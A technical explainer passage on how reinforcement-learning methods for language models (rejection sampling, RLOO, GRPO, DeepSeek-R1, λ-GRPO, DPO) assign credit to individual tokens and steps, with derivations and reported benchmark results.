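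Without expert demonstrations, a developer can let the model attempt each task several times, keep the attempts that pass, and fine-tune the model on those. This is called *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) places STaR and ReST-EM, two well-known methods for training models to reason, in this family. STaR trains a model on the reasoning it wrote that led to correct answers.

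The loss is the same as before, so every token again seems to have its own target. But the final result decided which tokens became targets. Suppose the model makes $G$ attempts at a task and $K$ of them pass. Write $g_i = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ for the direction that makes attempt $i$ more likely, and let $R_i$ be 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. The fine-tuning update is the average of $g_i$ over the passing attempts:

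$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i:\,R_i = 1} g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\, g_i \;=\; \frac{G}{K}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} R_i\, g_i}_{\text{policy gradient}}$$

The sum can include the failures because their reward is 0. The expression on the right is REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient without a baseline. The factor $G/K$ only changes the size of the step. So fine-tuning on successes uses trajectory-level credit and does not solve the credit-assignment problem. In the successful program repair, the redundant search gets a credit of 1, the same as the patch that fixed the bug. In the failed run, opening the right file gets a credit of 0.

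*Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) derives a similar result with rewards of +1 and −1, but has to assume that correct and incorrect answers differ only at a few steps. This assumption is unnecessary with rewards of 1 and 0.

The equivalence holds only for one task at a time, as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. If the trainer averages the successes within each task and then counts all tasks equally, the combined update can point in a different direction from the policy gradient. The weight of a task with a 1% success rate, relative to one with a 90% success rate, is then 90 times what it would be in the policy gradient.

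The equivalence also holds only while the model is still the one that produced the attempts. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows that further updates on the same data pull the model towards a fixed target, which is the mix of actions found in successful attempts:

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q^\pi(s, a)}{V^\pi(s)}$$

In the repair task, the target policy opens the right file 80% of the time, up from 50%. It still opens the wrong file 20% of the time because one in five attempts that open the wrong file recovers and enters the training data.

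Russo proves that exact imitation of successes cannot lower the success rate. But when there are only a few successes to copy, useless steps such as the redundant search may appear in them too often by chance, and the model will then learn to take those steps more often. Discarding failures increases this noise. In the coin-flip example with 100 decisions, credits of 1 and 0 for success and failure give the same average update as +½ and −½, but it takes 198 attempts instead of 99 to reduce the noise to the size of the signal.

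Improvement can also be very slow. Russo gives the example of two slot machines that pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. A model that picks each equally often succeeds 50% of the time, and training it to imitate its successes exactly raises that to 50.005%. Always choosing the better machine would give 50.5%.

If attempts have graded scores, a trainer might try to speed up training by keeping only the highest-scoring ones. Russo simulates 100 machines, 99 of which give either very high or very low rewards that average 0.5, while one reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high cut-off favours the reliable machine. A cut-off that is too high favours the volatile machines, because only they produce scores that extreme, so the trainer credits luck and the average reward falls.

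### Removing bad steps from successful attempts

Several teams have measured how much these bad steps hurt performance by *masking* them, which means leaving a step in the model's input but removing it from the loss. The model can then learn the recovery that follows a mistake without learning to make the mistake.

*WebSTAR* (He, Chawla and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effect, from training models to use web browsers. The researchers collected successful attempts by an OpenAI agent and had another model, o4-mini, score each step from 0 to 10. The judge lowered a step's score if it could identify a better one, so redundant steps lost points as well as wrong ones. Fewer than half the steps scored above 5, even though every attempt had succeeded. Training on all 97,000 steps gave an average success rate of 29.9% across ten websites, while training on only the 46,000 that scored above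 5 gave 39.6%.

Other experiments found smaller effects. Tao and colleagues masked steps that produced an error message, such as badly formed commands, in software-repair attempts of up to 100 turns. *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) masked steps that a stronger model had marked as wrong in simulated household, shopping and science tasks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude 4 Sonnet to label the harmful steps in software-repair attempts.

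| Task | Masked steps | Result without masking | Result with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Scored 5 or less by a judge | 29.9% | 39.6% |
| Software repair, 8-billion-parameter model | Produced an error message | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Software repair, 32-billion-parameter model | Produced an error message | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Household, shopping and science tasks | Marked wrong by a stronger model | 0.665 (average reward) | 0.672 (average reward) |
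| Software repair, 32-billion-parameter model | Labelled harmful by Claude 4 Sonnet | 32.2% | 29.4% |

In the last row, masking made results worse, possibly because the labels were poor. When Slinko and colleagues checked their judge against 444 steps they had labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. It also flagged only 4% of the steps in successful attempts, so masking had far less to remove than in the web experiment. In the household tasks, masking lowered the average reward from 0.816 to 0.716 on familiar types of task. Chen and colleagues suggest that wrong actions do little harm there and may even help the model explore.

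The attempts in these experiments came from other models, or from a model working with a stronger one's corrections, rather than from the trained model's own successes. Selecting attempts by outcome still gives every step equal credit, so the web result is good evidence that equal credit can substantially hurt performance. The judge assigns credit by deciding which steps stay in the loss, but it also contributes its own knowledge of how to use a website, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of equal credit.

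Developers now use this kind of filtering with some caution. The training process for *Iris* (2026), a search agent, uses a judge to find redundant searches and invented tool names, but masks at most 10% of the turns in any attempt. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) reports that training on carefully edited software-repair attempts raised success rates by up to 10.8 percentage points over training on attempts selected by outcome alone. This training also cut the cost of running the agent by about 15%, as expected if the agent had learned fewer detours.

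Selecting attempts by outcome discards the good steps in failed ones, which are also useful. Tao and colleagues added 4,000 attempts in which the agent found the faulty file but failed to fix the bug, and the success rate rose from 41.0% to 42.2%. Slinko and colleagues got 30.9% with 5,000 successful attempts. Adding 5,000 failed ones lowered the result to 28.5%, but adding them with the harmful steps masked raised it to 32.2%.

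## One credit for the whole attempt

Fine-tuning on successes discards the failed attempts. Most current reinforcement learning for language models also learns from failures, but it still uses trajectory-level credit. Some researchers defend this as more than a convenient shortcut, arguing that a response is a single action, so there is no credit to divide.

### The one-action argument

Until 2024 the standard method for training language models on human preferences was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO treats every token as an action and trains a critic to predict the final reward from each partial response. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argued that this machinery is unnecessary. Their case has three premises:

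1. The reward comes once, at the end. A reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response, scores the finished text and nothing before it.
2. Adding a token changes the state in a fully predictable way, because the new state is the old text plus that token.
3. A pretrained model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible continuations, so updates are less noisy than the huge number of possible responses would suggest.

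The first two premises allow the trainer to treat the whole response as one action, taken as soon as the prompt is known. The third is meant to make it practical to learn from that single action. Ahmadian and colleagues cite work from 2017 that treated a whole output as one action, but they made the first full argument for training language models on human preferences this way.

With only one action, training needs no critic. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, is enough, with a baseline to reduce the noise. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two baselines. One was a running average of all the rewards seen so far in training. The other, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the average of the others:

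$$\text{credit}_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j$$

They trained two open models, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B, to hold helpful and harmless conversations, and also trained Pythia to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then judged how often each trained model's response beat a reference response from the dataset.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
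| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 4 responses | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 2 responses | 72.1% | 37.7% | 58.4% |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| REINFORCE, critic as baseline | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
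| DPO (trains directly on preference pairs) | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat fine-tuning on the best response in all six comparisons with the same number of samples, which suggests that the worse responses are worth learning from. REINFORCE beat PPO by between 3 and 23 points. The 23-point gap probably has little to do with credit assignment. In that run, the Llama model trained with PPO wrote replies of about 17 tokens, against 47 for REINFORCE, so something else had probably gone wrong.

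The two REINFORCE rows are a cleaner test. One uses a critic to supply a separate baseline for every token, and the other uses a single running average for all tokens. The version with the critic did no better, and in the Llama test it did 3 points worse.

Ahmadian and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, a PPO setting that controls how much PPO relies on its critic. At $\lambda = 1$, a token's credit is essentially the final reward minus the critic's prediction at that point. At $\lambda = 0$, it is the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next, which is how the program-repair example divided credit. Reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0. If the critic had been exact, those changes would have been the true advantages, and $\lambda = 0$ would have minimized noise without adding bias, so the critic was most likely inaccurate. That is a good reason to drop the critic,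 but it doesn't show that dividing credit accurately would be useless.

The responses were also short, averaging 17 to 104 tokens in the Llama test depending on the method, so these experiments couldn't show what happens over thousands of tokens.

### Testing the premises

The coin-flip example, in which one choice out of 100 decides the result, satisfies the first two premises exactly. The reward comes at the end, and each choice extends the list of choices so far. A trainer can treat the whole list as one action, picked from $2^{100}$ possible lists. This doesn't change the update, and it still takes 99 attempts to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. So the problem can be written as a single step when the first two premises hold, but that doesn't mean it can be learned in few attempts.

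A single final reward removes the easiest way to divide credit. As Shen and colleagues explain, the usual first improvement on REINFORCE is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. This changes nothing when the only reward comes after every action.

Predictable text makes credit easier to divide, because the trainer can return to any partial response, have the model finish it many times, and count how often it succeeds. The second premise is therefore a better reason to measure each step's contribution than to ignore it.

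Ahmadian and colleagues tested the third premise, an empirical claim, on the Llama model they had fine-tuned for dialogue. After the first token, the most likely token had about 60% of the probability on average, and the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, had over 90%. This concentration reduces noise but still leaves an enormous number of possible responses. If the most likely token had a probability of exactly 60% at every step, the most likely 60-token response would appear about once in 20 trillion attempts.

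A sensible continuation may also be wrong. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to train Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on competition-style mathematics by reinforcement learning alone. The model got about 1% of the training problems right and often repeated words, so they had to fine-tune it on 10,000 correct answers from a stronger model before using reinforcement learning. The third premise may hold for a polite reply but not for a hard mathematics problem, and whether it holds for a given problem may depend on the model.

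The second premise fails once tools or users respond. A model can't know exactly what a command will return, and it chooses its next command after seeing the result, so it doesn't choose the whole attempt at the start. Trajectory-level credit is still right on average, but it now includes randomness from the environment as well as from the model. If a test server times out on one in five correct repairs, those repairs count as failures, and training makes the model less likely to produce them.

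Shen and colleagues list delayed feedback and credit assignment among the problems in training agents. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on models that operate graphical interfaces, adds step-level rewards to GRPO to separate useful actions from redundant ones.

### How GRPO works

GRPO came out in the same year as *Back to Basics*, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It too drops the critic and compares responses to the same prompt. This saves a lot of memory, because a critic is usually about as large as the model it helps to train. One round of training goes as follows:

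1. The current model writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same question.
2. A program or a reward model scores each attempt. For mathematics the reward $R_i$ may simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean reward, $\bar R$, from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, $d$, which measures how spread out the rewards are:
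$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{d}$$
4. Every token in attempt $i$ gets the credit $A_i$.
5. The trainer updates the model to make tokens with positive credit more likely and tokens with negative credit less likely.
6. The updated model writes new attempts, and the process repeats.

The quantity $A_i$ that GRPO papers call an advantage is a property of the whole attempt, not an estimate of any single token's advantage. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that GRPO also has a version for rewards on intermediate steps, in which a token's credit is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that follow. The version with one final reward became standard.

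Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each token in the two correct attempts gets a credit of 0.75 / 0.43 = +1.73, and each token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. The table gives the credits for other results alongside RLOO's.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | GRPO credit if correct | GRPO credit if wrong | RLOO credit if correct | RLOO credit if wrong |
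|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +1.00 | −0.14 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.57 | −0.57 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.14 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

Both GRPO and RLOO give a success more credit when successes are rarer in its group. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds weight to questions where most attempts succeed or most fail. Relative to a group with four successes, a group with one counts about 1.5 times as much under GRPO as under RLOO.

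When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean. The formula would then divide zero by zero, which software avoids by adding a tiny constant to the denominator, so every credit is 0. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a group gives no learning signal. These groups are common when the question is easy or hard for the model. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, fewer than 1% of groups of eight have identical rewards. That share rises to 43% when the chance is 10% or 90%, and to 92% when it is 1% or 99%.

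This comes from comparing attempts within a group, not from giving one credit to the whole attempt. REINFORCE with a running average of 0.5 would give eight failed attempts a credit of −0.5 each, though much of that would only reflect that the question was hard.

One remedy is to sample more attempts. Lambert notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, since an attempt's credit depends entirely on how it compares with the rest of its group. At a 10% success rate, increasing the group from eight attempts to 16 reduces the share of uniform groups from 43% to 19%. Another remedy is to discard the uniform groups. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong attempt, a filter that *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also uses. This wastes the computation used to generate the discarded attempts.

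The update in step 5 usually maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\Big(w_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(w_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)\;-\;\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the length of attempt $i$, and $w_{i,t}$ is the probability the model now gives token $t$ divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the attempt. For the first update this ratio is 1, and the first term gives the ordinary policy gradient with credit $A_i$ on every token, divided by the attempt's length. If the trainer makes further updates from the same attempts, the *clip* function removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$, often about 0.2. The last term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and DAPO omits it. Neither the clipping nor the penalty depends on which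 tokens mattered to the result.

### DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported the result that made trajectory-level credit standard. DeepSeek trained its experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning first. Fixed rules checked whether the final answer was right and whether the response had the required format. Nothing scored the intermediate reasoning, partly because DeepSeek feared that a learned scoring model would lead to reward hacking.

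Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536, and the whole attempt received a single credit. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

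During training, the model also began to write longer responses, check its own work and try alternative approaches, though the reward did not directly target any of these behaviours. This is strong evidence that one credit per attempt can teach useful intermediate behaviour. Attempts that include a check succeed more often, so over millions of attempts checking gets positive credit on average, even though it is never credited separately.

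DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO in a smaller experiment, training a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. PPO did much worse than GRPO with $\lambda$ at the usual default of 0.95, but came close with $\lambda$ at 1, which agrees with what Ahmadian and colleagues found for dialogue. DeepSeek's explanation is that long reasoning is particularly hard for a critic to evaluate, because the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. At $\lambda = 1$, PPO uses the complete final reward, like GRPO, so the comparison is again evidence against relying on an inaccurate critic, but doesn't show how well an accurate one would work.

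The starting model matters a great deal here. DeepSeek writes that the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. The data also included web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. If every question had the base model's initial AIME success rate of 15.6%, a group of 16 attempts would have a 93% chance of containing at least one success. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a 1% success rate, the chance would be 15%.

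The result also provides little evidence about tasks with many turns. On the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified, R1-Zero scored 43.2%, barely above the 42.0% of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model built on the same base. DeepSeek attributes the small gain to slow evaluation, which kept it from doing much reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks, so the score isn't evidence that trajectory-level credit fails on such long tasks.

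The recipe was simple, and it spread quickly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, said in September 2025 that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. By November 2026, *G3PO* (2026) described GRPO as often seen as the successor to PPO as the most widely adopted method.

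### Few tokens carry real choices

Wang and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, studied why one credit works over 10,000 tokens or more by measuring how uncertain the model is at each token. They used *entropy*, which is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and about 0.69 when it is choosing between two equally likely ones.

Of over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems, about half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.67, roughly that of a coin flip. The high-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of the reasoning, such as "wait", "however", "suppose" and "since". The low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word, a piece of code or a mathematical expression.

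Wang and colleagues then trained each of three Qwen3 models twice with DAPO, once normally and once using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy for updates. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Updates from all tokens | Updates from the top 20% only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

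Training on only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens did no harm, and it helped the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the other 80%, so the learning seems to happen mainly at the uncertain tokens. Pretraining largely decides where these are. At the end of normal training on the 14-billion-parameter model, about 87% of the positions in the most uncertain fifth were the same as in the base model.

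This explains part of the puzzle. A response of 10,000 tokens contains perhaps 2,000 real choices, but those 2,000 tokens still all get the same credit. An uncertain token also may not matter. For example, entropy is high where a model gives "but" and "however" similar probabilities, yet either word may lead to the same answer.

Wang and colleagues think the larger models improved because of exploration. Models trained on the top 20% of tokens kept a higher overall entropy and wrote longer responses, so they kept trying different approaches for longer. Dropping the other tokens is unlikely to have helped by removing noise, since near-certain tokens add little noise. The method also beat normal training on Llama-3.1-8B after its preliminary fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues find that result less convincing because both versions scored so low.

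### Attempts that share a beginning

A second explanation is that GRPO does divide credit, even though it has no explicit step for doing so. Sullivan and Koller (2025) proved in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that when several attempts in a group start with the same text, the update is the same as if the trainer had given that text its own reward.

Suppose that five of eight attempts at the program repair begin with the same command, which opens the right file, and four of those five succeed. The other three open different files and fail. Half the group succeeds, so GRPO gives +1 to every token of a successful attempt and −1 to every token of a failed one. The shared command gets +1 four times and −1 once, an average of +0.6. GRPO's formula would give the same number if the command had its own reward of 0.8, the success rate of the attempts that start with it: (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5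 = +0.6. So within a single group, the credit from the successful attempts offsets the failed attempt's penalty on the command.

Sullivan and Koller arrange the attempts in a group as a tree that branches wherever two attempts first differ. The implicit reward for each stretch of text between branches is the average final reward of the attempts that pass through it. After its last branch, an attempt shares no further text with the others, and its remaining tokens get the ordinary trajectory-level credit.

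The exact equality depends on how the trainer computes the update:

- The trainer must average over all the tokens in the group at once. The original GRPO formula first divides by each attempt's length, so copies of the same command in a short and a long attempt carry different weights and don't cancel in the same way.
- The trainer must make only one update from each batch of attempts, so that clipping plays no part. DeepSeek split each batch for R1-Zero into 16 smaller ones and updated the model after each, so the equality wouldn't hold exactly there.

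The result matters in practice only if attempts also share a substantial amount of text. Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found some branching in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six attempts, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This is a weak test, because two attempts that share only their first word create a branch. Sullivan and Koller also measured how much of each attempt was shared, which is more informative. The shared portion grew sharply during training as the model's responses became more alike.

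The text has to match token for token, so if two agents describe their plans in different words and then open the same file, the theorem does not apply to that shared decision. The implicit reward also only regroups terms already in the update, so it neither adds information nor reduces noise. It explains how credit for early steps can be roughly right within one group, but it does not help with the long stretches of text that appear in only one attempt.

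Sullivan and Koller see a flaw in the implicit reward. If one excellent attempt shares its beginning with several bad ones, GRPO makes that beginning less likely, and the effect grows with the number of attempts that share it. Their modified version, λ-GRPO (a different λ from PPO's), divides each token's contribution by that number.

One experiment compared GRPO with λ-GRPO by training GPT-2, a small, old language model, to make four left-or-right choices in a row. In one setting, a single target path had a reward of 1, every other path with the same first move had a reward of −1, and the remaining eight paths had a reward of 0.7. The model trained with GRPO found the target path early in training but never took it by the end, while the model trained with λ-GRPO ended up taking it 75% of the time.

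Better credit assignment wouldn't have fixed this. When a model chooses at random, the target's first move leads to an average reward of −0.75 and the alternative leads to 0.7, so the first move's exact advantage is negative too, because the current policy usually fails to follow it with the right moves. λ-GRPO does better because it weakens the update against that move, even though the update is correct on average. This gives the model more time to discover what the move could lead to.

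λ-GRPO had a higher average score than GRPO across five mathematics benchmarks in three of four training runs, with models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Its largest lead was 55.8% to 48.4%, in a run where GRPO lowered the model's score from an initial 51.8%.

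## Preference optimisation and implicit token-level credit

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) also compares attempts at the same prompt, but it works from existing pairs of responses and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) by treating the whole response as one action. A year later, two of them and new co-authors argued that a model trained this way also learns how much each token contributed to the result. If they are right, labels on complete responses are enough to produce token-level credit without training a critic.

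### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

The derivation starts from the usual aim of training on human preferences, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reference is usually the model as it was before this stage of training. For a prompt $x$, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

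where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The penalty is the average of $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own responses, and substituting this in turns the objective into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The normalising term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the objective is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. An extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others when $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$.

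This formula is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. DPO gets round that by solving for the reward:

$$R(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The data consist of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, sets the probability of preferring $y_w$ at $\sigma(R(x, y_w) - R(x, y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. Putting the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, and making the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

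$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

DPO is almost as simple to run as supervised fine-tuning, because the trainer only has to compute the probabilities that two models assign to existing text.

### Every token gets the same weight

Call the expression inside $\sigma$ the margin, $m$. Each pair then moves the parameters in the direction

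$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t} \mid x, y_{w,<t}) - \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t} \mid x, y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

DPO gives every token of the preferred response a credit of $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ and every token of the rejected one $-\beta\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin by which the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5, falls to about 0.05 when $m = 3$, and rises to about 0.95 when $m = -3$. DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly, but within a response it gives a decisive token the same credit as filler.

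Suppose the model being trained writes two attempts at a task and only one passes. RLOO, which compares each attempt with the others in its group, gives +1 to every token of the passing attempt and −1 to every token of the failing one. DPO's first update on that pair points in the same direction, so its average over many such pairs follows the policy gradient for that task. Later updates differ because DPO reuses the same pairs and gives less weight to those it has already learned.

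Learning from preference pairs is also as noisy as the ordinary policy gradient. In the coin-flip example, where one flip out of 100 decides the result, each pair consists of a success and a failure. The decisive flip differs in every pair, so it always gets a push in the right direction. Each of the other 99 flips differs in about half the pairs, and then gets an equally large push in a random direction. The noise shrinks to the size of the signal after about 50 pairs, or 99 attempts, which is as many attempts as the ordinary policy gradient needed.

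### What a pair can isolate

DPO can still single out a token when the two responses are nearly identical. Suppose both begin with the same text $p$, then differ in one token, $a$ in the preferred response and $b$ in the rejected one, and then end with the same text $q$. The difference between their log-probabilities is

$$\underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(p \mid x)}}_{=\,0} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid x, p)}{\pi_\theta(b \mid x, p)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(q \mid x, p, a)}{\pi_\theta(q \mid x, p, b)}$$

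The shared beginning cancels exactly in both the loss and the gradient. Where the two responses differ, the update raises the model's score for $a$, lowers its score for $b$ by the same amount, and leaves every other token's score unchanged. The credit is accurate because of how the pair was chosen.

The shared ending cancels only partly, because the same words now follow different text. The remainder makes the ending less likely after the mistake, even if every word of it is right. *Alignment with Fill-In-the-Middle for Enhancing Code Generation* (2025) describes this problem in programs, where one faulty line leads DPO to penalise the correct lines below it. Most of the code in a failed program is usually correct, so DPO needs a lot of data to make up for these penalties. The paper's remedy is to compare only the segments that differ and supply the surrounding code as context.

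In the program repair example, the successful run and the failed run both open the right file first. If the two commands match token for token, their terms cancel in the DPO loss, so the failed run no longer makes the agent less likely to open that file. The pair doesn't make the agent more likely to open it either, because neither run opened a different file first. The redundant search appears only in the successful run, so DPO still reinforces it.

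Suppose two 64-turn software-repair attempts choose different commands at the first turn. After that, no token in one attempt follows the same text as a token in the other, so nothing cancels exactly. If the failed attempt made 39 sound moves before a fatal mistake at turn 40, DPO pushes down the probability of all 39 as hard as that of the mistake. Other preference pairs have to correct this, just as other attempts correct trajectory-level credit.

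### The claim that DPO learns token-level values

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, repeated the derivation with each token as an action. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$ they obtained

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the advantage, except that $V^*$ is the value under the best policy for the penalised objective instead of the current policy. The left-hand side, the *implicit reward*, is easy to compute for any token and measures how much more likely the token is under the trained model than under the reference model. The title refers to $Q^*$, the optimal action value, because on this reading a language model's raw scores for possible next tokens act as action values.

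The program-repair example illustrates what this would achieve. Suppose the reference model has the success rates given there, the only reward is 1 for a working repair, and $\beta = 1$. Then the optimal value of a state is $\log(1 - p + p\,e)$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference model succeeds from that state.

| Action | Ordinary advantage | Implicit reward at DPO's exact optimum |
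|---|---|---|
| Open the right file | +0.3 | +0.24 |
| Redundant search | 0 | 0 |
| Correct patch | +0.2 | +0.14 |
| Bad patch | −0.8 | −0.86 |

A model trained to the exact optimum would therefore give the redundant search no credit, even though every training update gave it the same weight as the patch. This is possible because equal credit is right on average, and enough averaging would lead to the optimum.

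This result applies to a real model only under three conditions. The next state must follow predictably from the action, which holds when a model only adds tokens to its own text. The model must also reach the exact optimum. Finally, the Bradley–Terry model must be able to fit the preferences with a finite difference in reward. It can't when a test decides which attempt wins, because the passing attempt always beats the failing one. Training can then keep lowering the loss by widening the margin, without ever reaching an optimum.

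The remaining condition is having enough data of the right kind. If every preferred solution includes both a check of the arithmetic and a polite closing line, and no rejected solution includes either, crediting the check or the closing line can reduce the loss equally well. Determining which deserves the credit requires pairs in which one appears without the other. Rafailov and colleagues accept that the training data determine how close the learned advantage comes to the true one.

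Rafailov and colleagues tested token-level credit on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The correct summary of one post said that the writer had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. They changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, then coloured each token by its implicit reward. Both errors stood out, while the scores of the other words changed little. They call the result qualitative and do not report how often the scores find an error. The example is also an easy case, since DPO is best at isolating contrasts like a wrong fact in an otherwise unchanged text.

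They also tested whether searching for the most probable complete summary finds better summaries, as it should if the model's probabilities encode values. Keeping the five most promising partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the win rate against the reference summaries by 10–15%. Keeping more than five made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, which they interpreted as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward.

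### Measuring the token scores

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well implicit rewards locate mistakes using ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or recognise that there is none. With Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, DPO's implicit rewards scored 27.8 out of 100. Another version, trained to predict from every partial solution whether the final answer would be right, scored 39.1. Both learned only from the correctness of final answers, so those labels contained more information about individual steps than DPO extracted. Gao and colleagues attribute DPO's lower score to training that constrains only the sum of the token scores, even though the scores are later used individually.

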